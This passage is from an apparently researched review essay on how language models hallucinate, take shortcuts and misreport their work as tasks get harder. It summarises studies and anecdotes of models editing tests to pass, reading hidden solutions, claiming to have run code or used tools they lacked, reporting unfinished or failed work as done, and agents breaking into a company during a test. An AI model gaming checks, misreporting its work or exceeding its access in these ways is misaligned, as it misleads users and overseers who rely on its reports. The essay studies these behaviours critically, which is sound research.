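| Low | 80.3% | 64.4% | 94.9% | 77.9% |
| Medium | 82.2% | 63.5% | 94.1% | 76.9% |
| High | 83.9% | 61.5% | 96.6% | 84.3% |
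| Highest | 86.2% | 64.4% | 95.3% | 78.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained most on questions that ask for details visible in the record, where its accuracy rose from 74% to 91%. On uncertainty questions, a little reasoning helped about as much as the maximum. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on these with low or medium reasoning than with none, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention. The evidence for this is weak, because high reasoning gave the best result and, with only about 100 such questions, the drop from 80.8% to 76.9% is four answers.

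In the grid worlds, reasoning sometimes increased errors. On questions about consequences, Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 20% without reasoning to 27% with the maximum amount. Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern, while GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that these questions require a model to simulate future events, and that longer reasoning gives it more chances to make up an intermediate state.

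They also divided each route through the grid worlds into fifths. The typical error rate rose by 5.1 percentage points per fifth when models were only shown the route, and by 6.6 when the questions came up in a conversation about navigating it. When the results are split by type of world, the error rate rose substantially only in worlds with several connected rooms, by 6.5 points per fifth. In the other types it barely changed or fell. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the overall increase is larger than the increase in any single type. At most, they suggest that errors accumulate when a model has more places to keep track of.

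Hallucination was strongly linked to poor work in a small sample of industrial tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which teams built systems to diagnose faults and plan maintenance for equipment such as chillers. Every team had to use LLaMA-3-70B. Across 22 scenarios, the correlation between hallucination rate and overall task quality was about −0.93. The three hardest scenarios in each of the two rounds involved maintenance work orders, and all six had hallucination rates above 73%.

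Treating the 22 scenarios as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.84 to −0.97 for this correlation, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But a language model graded both measures, and avoiding hallucination was one of the six qualities it scored. If the overall score included that quality, some of the correlation would follow automatically. The result is evidence that the overall false-answer rate is higher on harder tasks, but it doesn't show how often the systems could have abstained.

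### Whether a computing limit forces false answers

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that hallucination is unavoidable beyond a certain amount of computation. Their argument starts from the work a model does to read a prompt. If the prompt has N tokens and the model represents each one as a list of *d* numbers, this takes roughly

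N² × d

operations, whatever the prompt asks. They measured about 109 billion operations when a small Llama model processed any prompt of 17 tokens.

Some tasks need more steps than this, whatever method is used. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes on the order of *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which establishes that some problems can be solved with more computing time but not with less. They add that one model often can't check another's work, because checking can take as many steps as solving.

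The theorem they rely on is sound, but their conclusion does not follow for every such task. The theorem shows that some problems cannot be solved within a given time limit as inputs grow without bound, which doesn't imply that a model must fail on a particular problem of ordinary size. Since N is larger than *n*, a task that takes *n*³ steps can exceed N² × *d* only if *n* is larger than *d*, which is in the thousands for many models.

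The matrix multiplication example has a further problem. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ steps by the usual method. But if the prompt contains both grids, it has at least 2*n*² tokens, so reading it takes at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations. By this measure, the model always does more computation than the task requires, so if it gets the answer wrong, the cause is not too few operations.

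Another example asks a model to list every string of *k* tokens that can be made from a set of *n* tokens. There are *n*^*k* such strings, and a long enough list would exceed any model's output limit. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model can't say how many strings there are, but that requires only the formula. With two tokens and a length of 20, the answer is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

Written reasoning weakens the argument further, because the model does another round of computation for each token it writes. A calculation too large for one round can be spread over thousands. Sikka and Sikka believe that the limit still applies to reasoning models, but present this as an intuition to examine in later work. Their reasons are that each round is still limited and that the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. The limit on each round does not rule out tasks that split into small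 steps. The number of tokens is a real constraint, but it depends on how much the developer allows a model to write. A model with 64,000 tokens could list all 1,024 strings of length 10 in the example above, but not the million or so of length 20.

They also cite the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found, but a shortage of operations can't explain it. The models in that study failed a river crossing puzzle of 11 moves and began to fail Tower of Hanoi puzzles at 255 moves, far too few steps to exhaust their computation.

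A model can use tools to avoid doing a long calculation itself. Sikka and Sikka give the example of confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which requires comparing about 10^17 routes without shortcuts. Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the shortest route in roughly 20² × 2^20 steps, about 420 million, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. A model could write and run such a program, but it could also write a faulty one, or claim to have run one when it hadn't. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention combining models with more rigorous methods as a way around the limit.

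A model will fail at a task that is beyond it, but it doesn't have to give a false answer. It can reply that the list would be too long or that it has not confirmed the route is the shortest, and neither reply requires the calculation it can't do. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about their unbreakable cipher.

Whether a wrong result is a hallucination depends on the definition. Sikka and Sikka count correct answers as hallucinations if the model reaches them by accident. Fan and colleagues would probably treat a wrong number in a matrix product as a reasoning slip. If a model presented an incomplete list as complete, that false statement would count as a hallucination under almost any definition.

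Models may easily recognise that a task is impossible when the prompt shows its size, as with a request for a million strings. Hidden difficulty is harder to recognise, and models often attempt the task even when the obstacle is visible. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, asked 12 models to plan household tasks for a robot. In one version, they removed every object the task required from the scene description, so the right response was to make no plan.

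In one of the two simulated settings, 57% of the objects mentioned by a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were not in the scene, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were impossible because objects were missing, not because they required too much computation. Both models received the same impossible requests, so impossibility alone did not determine how much each made up.

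A low hallucination rate did not always mean a model had refused, either. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, some models planned to turn on the shower instead. The shower was real, so the plan contained no invented object, but the models neither carried out the request nor told the user it was impossible.

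## Do models take more shortcuts on harder tasks?

A model that can't do a task can sometimes still pass the task's test. For example, instead of fixing a program, it might edit the test that the program fails. This kind of shortcut, also called reward hacking, satisfies the test but defeats its purpose. A model that can't do a task has a similar choice to one that can't answer a question, because both can either admit failure or produce something that looks like success. But a shortcut is not itself a hallucination, since the model need not state anything false.

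Most experiments suggest that models take more shortcuts as tasks get harder, although many samples are small and some comparisons change more than the difficulty. As with false answers, a rise could have two causes. If a model takes shortcuts only when it can't succeed honestly, then

share of runs with a shortcut = (1 − honest success rate) × willingness

Willingness is the share of runs without an honest success in which the model takes a shortcut instead of failing. If willingness stays at 40% while the honest success rate falls from 90% to 10%, the share of runs with a shortcut rises from 4% to 36%. Models also take shortcuts on tasks they could have done honestly, which the formula leaves out.

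### Games with planted shortcuts

The most direct test comes from Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had models play text versions of games with access to a simulated folder of files. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code, which had an exploitable bug. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A program recorded whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug, so the results did not depend on anyone's judgement.

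Each game had five levels of difficulty.

| Game | What changed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Five models (GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus) played each game ten times at each level, or 750 runs in total. For most models and games, the share of runs with a shortcut rose steadily with difficulty.

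Ten games is a small sample. If a model takes a shortcut in three of them, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, so a difference between two neighbouring levels could easily be due to chance. A rise across most of the 15 combinations of model and game is harder to explain that way.

Longer games might also give models more opportunities to cheat. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so a model has many more turns in which it might open a file. In Wordle, allowing fewer guesses makes the game harder but also shorter, so extra turns can't explain a rise in cheating there. In one Wordle game with only two guesses, a model began by reading the source code. It noted the limit, found that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, and planned to exploit this.

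The prompt did not forbid models from opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. The same rule applied at every level, so it can't explain the rise by itself. But a harder game may give a model more reason to explore, and some of that exploration would count as cheating.

The effort a shortcut takes also affects how often models use it. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the solution in six increasingly awkward places, and models used it less often as it became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the solution when the prompt gave its location, and never otherwise.

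Stressful prompts had little effect overall, though Claude and Gemini took fewer shortcuts under greater stress. Some of these prompts promised rewards and punishments, and others told the model that its existence depended on winning. An explicit ban on hacks reduced shortcuts in all five models but did not eliminate them.

Long sessions can increase cheating even if the games don't get harder. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several games before taking their first shortcut. After that, they almost always took it again.

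### Coding problems near the limit

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real software. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 problems from large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The models had no internet access and no later version of the code, so they could not look up the answer. Gui counted a shortcut attempt when a model searched for a later version or for the hidden tests instead of working out a fix from the code it had.

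Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied when models attempted a problem repeatedly. If the reward is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the chance of passing is *p*, its standard deviation is

√(p × (1 − p))

This spread is zero for problems that models always solve or always fail, and it peaks at 0.5 when *p* is one half, which is the capability limit. A problem that models solve 12% of the time has the same spread as one they solve 88% of the time, about 0.32. The measure therefore identifies problems near the limit but can't distinguish very hard problems from easy ones. Some reported values are as high as 1.025, so the rewards must have used a wider scale than 0 to 1. Differences in partial credit could then also increase the spread.

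More models tended to search for the answer on problems with a larger spread. Of the eight models other than Claude Opus 4.8, seven searched on a problem with a spread of 1.025, and only two did on a problem with a spread of 0.698. No model searched on either of two problems with some of the smallest spreads. One of these involved correcting an email address in a copyright notice, and the other involved adding a label for a file type.

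This pattern is rough, since it comes from only 20 problems, all chosen to be challenging for models. The two problems without any attempts were also so simple that a model had little to look for. The order of events within a run gives the pattern some further support, since models typically tried to solve a problem honestly first and began searching when they got stuck.

Difficulty alone did not make every model cheat. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui treated as a baseline, inspected installed packages on only one problem, a build failure where inspecting them is a normal part of the work.

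### When honest success is impossible

Impossible tasks separate the two causes of a rise, because models can't succeed honestly and the rate of shortcuts equals their willingness to take them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that code could pass only by violating the instructions. For example, if the instructions implied that a function should return 2, a changed test might require 3.

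One of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems. The other, SWE-bench, consists of bugs to fix in real projects with many files. When Zhong and colleagues changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks.

How often GPT-5 cheated therefore varied greatly among tasks that were equally impossible. The greater complexity of SWE-bench may be one reason, since a contradiction is easier to overlook in a large project than in a short problem. But the models also had different instructions and more tools on SWE-bench, including ways to edit files, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the variation comes from complexity.

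Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of repeated failure. On SWE-bench tasks with directly contradictory tests, models cheated 33% of the time on average when they could submit only once, and 38% when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. The tasks were equally impossible either way, so failing may have made models more prone to cheat. However, each extra submission also gave them another chance to do so.

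Instructions had a much larger effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for human attention. This lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging a task is like answering "I don't know", so the result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess partly because tests give no credit for abstaining. A high cheating rate on a hard task may therefore depend on whether the model has an accepted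 way to give up.

### Longer and more complex tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that an early version of o3 took shortcuts in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%.

METR lists greater difficulty as one possible reason for the gap. It also notes that models could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of doing so. METR adds that the two sets of tasks used different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Detection also differed. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review, while on RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they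 had found cheating. Closer inspection on RE-Bench could therefore explain part of the gap.

These shortcuts were often not misunderstandings. METR asked o3 ten times whether a shortcut it had planned followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" each time. Instructions did not help much. On one task, METR tested four different instructions by adding each to the prompt and running each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 took shortcuts 80% of the time, compared with 95% when told to use only methods that the designer likely intended. That is a difference of three runs, so it doesn't show that the instruction increased shortcuts.

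*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a more controlled comparison between standard and harder versions of multi-step tasks, all of which had honest solutions. Across 13 models, the rate of shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more of them on the harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses shortcuts only while the model can still find an honest solution.

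A simpler possibility is that post-training left models with some willingness to cheat and did not stop working at some threshold. If a model can do nearly all the standard tasks honestly, it seldom needs a shortcut, so that willingness becomes visible only when the tasks get harder.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, so that each task needed the results of the one before, and found more cheating in longer chains. Chains of five small tasks had an average cheating rate of 2.3%, while chains of five full-size tasks had a rate of 8.1%. The number of tasks can't explain this difference, but each full-size task involved more steps and therefore more opportunities for shortcuts.

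Models also took shortcuts on tasks that they could do honestly. In one task, o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log file. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, closing off such shortcuts reduced cheating from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing the share of tasks that models completed. Models seem to have taken these shortcuts because they saved work.

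### A task with nothing to learn

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) seems to find that models cheat less when no honest method can work, so difficulty may not be all that matters. The study gave seven AI agents tables of made-up data and asked each to improve a program's predictions on a public test set. Each of the three tasks offered a shortcut that would raise the public score but fail on hidden data. Two language models judged whether the final program involved reward hacking.

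| Task | Honest approach | Shortcut | Judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Learn how the features predict the answer | Look up other answers from the same user or device | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Learn how the features predict the answer | Copy the answer from an almost identical training row | 72.5% |
| No signal | Recognise that nothing can beat chance | Fit the program to the public test answers | 16.3% |

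Overall, 57.1% of the judgements found hacking. The task without a signal had by far the lowest rate, even though its answers were random and no honest program could exceed 50% accuracy.

Part of the gap comes from how the studies define hacking. On the task without a signal, agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between programs, which the instructions forbade. The judges did not count this as hacking if the submitted program didn't use the leaked answers and scored near chance on the hidden data, but in Roth and colleagues' games, just opening the solution file counted. The two judges also disagreed most on the task without a signal, where one found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

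The definition also raised the other two rates. The judges counted a program as hacking if it did well on the public data and poorly on the hidden data, even if the agent had reached it through ordinary optimisation. Some agents may not have regarded looking up earlier results from the same user as cheating, since it can be a sensible way to make predictions. The shortcuts in those two tasks were also much easier to exploit than coin flips. The low rate on the third task is therefore weak evidence that impossible tasks discourage shortcuts, but it shows that difficulty has little effect on a measured rate if the shortcut is hard to use or the judges don't count it.

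By contrast, the share of judgements that found hacking fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that an honest pattern is easier to learn from more data. If so, agents cheated less as the honest task got easier. The task with shared sources did not follow this trend, perhaps because the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score.

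Random noise may also contribute to the trend, because it affects scores more when the test set is small. With 100 rows, the public test set has only 20. On the task without a signal, a program that guesses at random has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 of those 20 right. Selecting the best of many such programs produces a good public score that disappears on the hidden data, and a judge might mistake this for hacking.

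In preliminary experiments, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to improve the training of a small language model. They tried to provoke cheating by telling the agents that the results were for a funding demonstration, setting impossible targets and reducing the computing time for each experiment. None of the agents clearly cheated, though there were only a few runs. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because an open-ended task always leaves another honest adjustment to try.

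### An internal signal that a task is going badly

These results suggest that failing may matter more than difficulty itself. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that repeated failures produce a distinctive pattern of activity inside a model, and that this pattern makes cheating more likely.

To find the pattern, the researchers had three open-weight models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. In some stories the work went well, and in others attempts failed and problems returned. The researchers instructed the models to use no emotional language and never to say outright how the task was going. None of the stories involved cheating.

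A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues averaged these lists over each kind of story and subtracted one average from the other:

task badness = average activity when tasks go badly − average activity when they go well

They then removed components that also appeared in neutral conversations. This left a direction in the space of possible activity, and they could measure how far along it a model's activity lay at any moment. As a check, they told the models that a fix had failed N times and that the test had taken M seconds, varying both numbers. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

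The clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B on an impossible SWE-bench task from Zhong and colleagues. Over the ten turns before the model first cheated by editing a test, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's activity. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 points over the matching period. After the model cheated, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In the runs without cheating, which kept failing, it stayed at 5.6%.

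But high task badness did not mean that the model was about to cheat. In 73% of the honest runs, task badness reached the level at which the model began cheating in other runs. The rise in task badness within a run was better at separating cheating runs from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is chance), but it was still far from a reliable warning.

### Changing the signal

To test whether task badness affects cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added the task-badness direction to Qwen's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked. On one impossible task, the unaltered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting increasing amounts of the direction lowered the rate to 83%, 39%, 10% and then 0%. On a second task, the unaltered model cheated in 41% of runs, and adding the direction raised the rate to 75% and then 87%.

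After the moderate change that reduced cheating to 39%, the model still noticed that the tests contradicted each other. In the runs without cheating, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of submissions. When it did cheat, it did so later, typically at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Honest success was impossible throughout, so the change affected the model's willingness to cheat and not its ability to solve the task honestly. With the change that reduced cheating the most, the model stopped cheating but often reported that failing tests had passed.

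Other directions had smaller effects. Subtracting a direction built from stories about making progress on hard tasks reduced cheating from 97% to 77%, and subtracting one for impossibility reduced it to 80%. This suggests that a sense of failure matters more than difficulty. The comparison is imperfect, though, because subtracting a direction for nostalgia also lowered the rate, to 83%.

The changes were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before a shortcut. They show that the pattern can influence cheating, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that its normal variation probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

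Gemma-4-31B gave broadly similar results on an impossible coding task. It cheated in 42% of runs without intervention, 20% after the largest subtraction of the direction and 56% when the researchers added it. On business tasks where cheating meant opening a competitor's work, changing task badness had no clear effect. The instructions did not explicitly forbid using that work, so the model may not have treated it as a violation.

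GPT-OSS-20B does not fit the account. Its task badness was about as high in honest runs that failed as in runs with cheating, so the signal indicated failure but not whether the model would cheat. Subtracting the direction lowered the model's cheating rate from 18.7% to 4.0% on a competition problem that included a forbidden function for getting the answer. But one of two random directions reduced cheating even further, to 1 run in 146, apparently by making the model reason for longer. Adding task badness did not increase cheating.

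### Desperation and repeated failure

*Breaking Bad* builds on Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which describes internal representations of emotion concepts. These are patterns of activity that influence how a model behaves, but they don't show that it feels anything. According to the technology news site The Decoder, strengthening the one for "desperate" made Anthropic's model take more shortcuts, while strengthening the one for "calm" led to fewer. In some cases, the model cheated under the influence of "desperate" while its written reasoning remained methodical and calm, so a person reading only the text would have seen no sign of the pattern.

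Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built their own desperation direction for Qwen. Subtracting it lowered cheating from 97% to 64%, while subtracting task badness lowered it to 39%. The two ideas may be closer than this gap suggests. The researchers split task badness into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a part that didn't. Subtracting only the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, while subtracting only the remainder lowered it to 70%. The emotional part resembled a blend of desperation, shame, frustration and being overwhelmed, and subtracting that blend lowered cheating more than subtracting desperation alone.

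Stressful prompts barely changed how often models took shortcuts in games, which may seem to conflict with this work. One possible reason is that task badness rises with reported failures, and telling a model the stakes are high doesn't make it fail. This explanation would also fit models that began searching for answers only after getting stuck. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked failures within runs of only one or two tasks per model and did not vary difficulty step by step, so nobody yet knows whether task badness accounts for the rise that Roth and colleagues found.

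Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that failures under pressure are most likely late in long runs. They connect this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face while taking a very difficult cybersecurity test. They did not measure task badness in those agents, so the connection is a conjecture.

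## False accounts of work a model could not do

A shortcut leads to a hallucination when the model describes it as honest work. A model can also give a false account without taking a shortcut, if it fails at a task or skips part of it and reports it as done. For tasks that end in success or failure,

share of runs with a false report = (1 − success rate) × misreporting

where misreporting is the share of failed runs that the model describes as successful.

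### Tests in 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, includes two tests for false reports. In the first, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second test uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit dishonest claims, such as that the model had checked the code or was still working in the background. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra.

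The search test is better evidence than the coding tasks that Astra is more honest, because a more capable model still can't use a missing tool. On a fixed set of coding tasks, a stronger model has fewer failures to misreport, so it gives fewer false reports even if it is no more honest. For example, if two models each misreport 40% of their failures, the weaker one fails half the tasks at its capability limit and gives false reports in 20% of runs. On the difficulty curve with a = 1, a model two units stronger fails 12% of the same tasks and gives false reports in about 5% of runs, roughly a quarter of the weaker model's rate.

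OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such claims, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Neither test compared easier and harder versions of a task.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Each model wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. OpenAI's examples of these problems are exaggerated success and overstated confidence, but the figures also cover other kinds. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that were less common for Astra than for Sol.

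However, the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the monitor missing problems. The LessWrong forum essay *GPT-6 Astra* argues that some of the model's better behaviour, which OpenAI treats as good news, may be a warning sign.

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" when a model claims to have a tool it lacks or invents the contents of a file. The company reported that Opus 4.7 improved on this measure, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). Anthropic also tests whether a model corrects a user's false premise. Claude Mythos Preview did so 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the Mythos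 Preview system card.

### Invented tools, missing images and made-up working

In 2025, the nonprofit research group Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Futurism reported that o3 defended its invented results when users questioned them and even claimed to have used an external MacBook. A test that checks only the final answer can miss these false claims, because the answer can be right even when o3's account of how it got there is false.

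Transluce suggested that part of this behaviour might be explained by OpenAI's reasoning models not carrying their reasoning over from one turn to the next. When a user asked how o3 had reached a number, the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind it. But the model could still have told the user that, and the lost reasoning doesn't explain claims that o3 made in the same turn as the answer.

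When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 must have been better at detecting that the images were missing, or more likely to report it, since better chart reading couldn't help without the charts.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compared an easy and a hard calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model multiplied the square root of 0.64 by five, its internal activity matched the steps it wrote down. When the problem used the cosine of 23,423 instead, the model wrote down a value for the cosine, but the researchers found no sign that it had calculated one. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the model worked backwards to a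 cosine that would give 4. In both cosine versions, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one.

In this example, the model gave an accurate account of a calculation it could do and a false account of one it couldn't. But the researchers examined only a few prompts in one model, so the example shows one way false accounts can arise, but not how often they do.

### Greenblatt's case against current models

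Ryan Greenblatt makes the broadest claim that models misreport hard work, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He argues that models oversell their results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. His evidence comes mainly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

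In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It also skipped the testing he had asked for. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it said no.

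In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script's output showed that it had failed, but the model reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. Models also simulated parts of a cyberattack, which can be a reasonable intermediate step, and then presented mostly simulated results as full successes.

He tried to keep the model from stopping early by making it go through a checklist and write a set sentence confirming that it had finished. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't finished, and it also cited time limits that did not exist. Both are clear hallucinations under the definition used here, whatever the model's intention.

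Some of the false reports were about failure. Greenblatt found that models often called a result impossible when it was probably only difficult. This looks like an abstention, but the model is making a claim about the task that it hasn't established. A model that says only that it couldn't get the result may be accurate.

Early stopping seemed related to the length limit, though models didn't always stop close to it. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the 200,000 tokens it could take in at once. Opus 4.6 had a million-token window but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long outputs, or that running out of space during training may have caused models to fail.

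These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who acknowledges that his use is unusual. He often has models work for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of their ability. He has seen cheating in well over half of runs on some kinds of task, but doesn't know how widely this applies. His work also changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare.

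His criticism of developers' tests also applies to the coding test above. The tasks that push a model to its limit change as models improve, so a fixed test becomes easier and may stop producing the behaviour. He expected progress even on tasks that remained just as hard for the latest model. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected it to last longer on tasks where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

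### How training could reward a false report

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes mainly from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If the grader can't tell real success from apparent success, training rewards both.

A small model shows how difficulty enters. Let *p* be the chance that a model really succeeds, and *f* the chance that the grader accepts a false claim of success. Suppose that real successes earn 1 point and admitted failures earn nothing. A model that always reports truthfully earns *p* on average, while one that always claims success earns *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. The difference is

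gain from false reports = (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the grader accepts 30% of false claims, the gain is 0.03 points per task when the model succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.27 when it succeeds 10% of the time. If the grader catches every false claim, the gain is zero at any level of difficulty.

Hard tasks therefore give training more opportunities to reward false reports. But once the model has failed, a false report receives an average reward of *f*, however hard the task was. As with grading that rewards guesses, the incentive to give a false report doesn't get stronger near the limit unless *f* rises with difficulty. That is plausible when only an expert can check the hardest work. Greenblatt's examples don't separate the effect of a task being hard to do from the effect of it being hard to check, because his tasks were often both.

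A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes an experiment that supports the proposed cause. It used a word game called Word Chain, in which each pair of words had to appear together in a common phrase. During training, models learned to trick the grader by insisting that rare phrases were common, and they usually didn't mention this tactic in their written reasoning. The experiment shows that weak grading can produce such claims. It doesn't show that weak grading produced the ones Greenblatt saw, because training a commercial model is far more complex than training on this game.

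### What the replies add

Another commenter, who works at an AI lab, objects to the overall impression that *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives. The commenter thinks current models don't plan ways to cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked directly. Greenblatt agrees that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but is less sure that they don't plan to cover them up.

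A programmer reports that, several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then said the failing test had been failing before its changes. It almost never checked, so the claim was usually unsupported even if it was true. The programmer also reports that the model never finished restructuring code when the task required more than about 100 changes, and never acknowledged that the work was unfinished.

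Another reply quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to help write a paper. He found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. It also dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the variation looked too large, then smoothed the curve. Asking a model directly doesn't always reveal such problems. By that stage, Claude no longer found any mistakes when asked to check.

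Other replies give reasons for caution. One user found the problem much worse in Claude than in GPT models, and said it varied between GPT releases. Another questioned Greenblatt's comparison with a dishonest colleague, arguing that we suspect dishonesty if one person repeatedly makes the same false claim, but may conclude that the mistake is easy to make if a hundred new employees each make it once. A third noted that people in large organisations also play down their mistakes, since looking competent helps them get hired and promoted.

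These accounts make it unlikely that Greenblatt's experience was unique, but they can't show how common the behaviour is, because people with a complaint have more reason to reply.

### Telling a mistake from a misreport

On the Redwood Research blog, a reader asked Greenblatt how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. The difference depends on what information the model was using when it wrote the report. A false report that a program works is a misrepresentation if the model had detected the failure, and a mistake if it hadn't.

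The simplest test is to ask the model afterwards. Opus 4.5 usually admitted unfinished work at once, which shows that the evidence was available in its record of the session. o3 also rejected its own planned shortcut all ten times METR asked about it. But asking draws the model's attention to a problem it may not have considered while writing its report. Greenblatt notes that asking the model to explain itself may tell us little more than asking a second AI to read the transcript.

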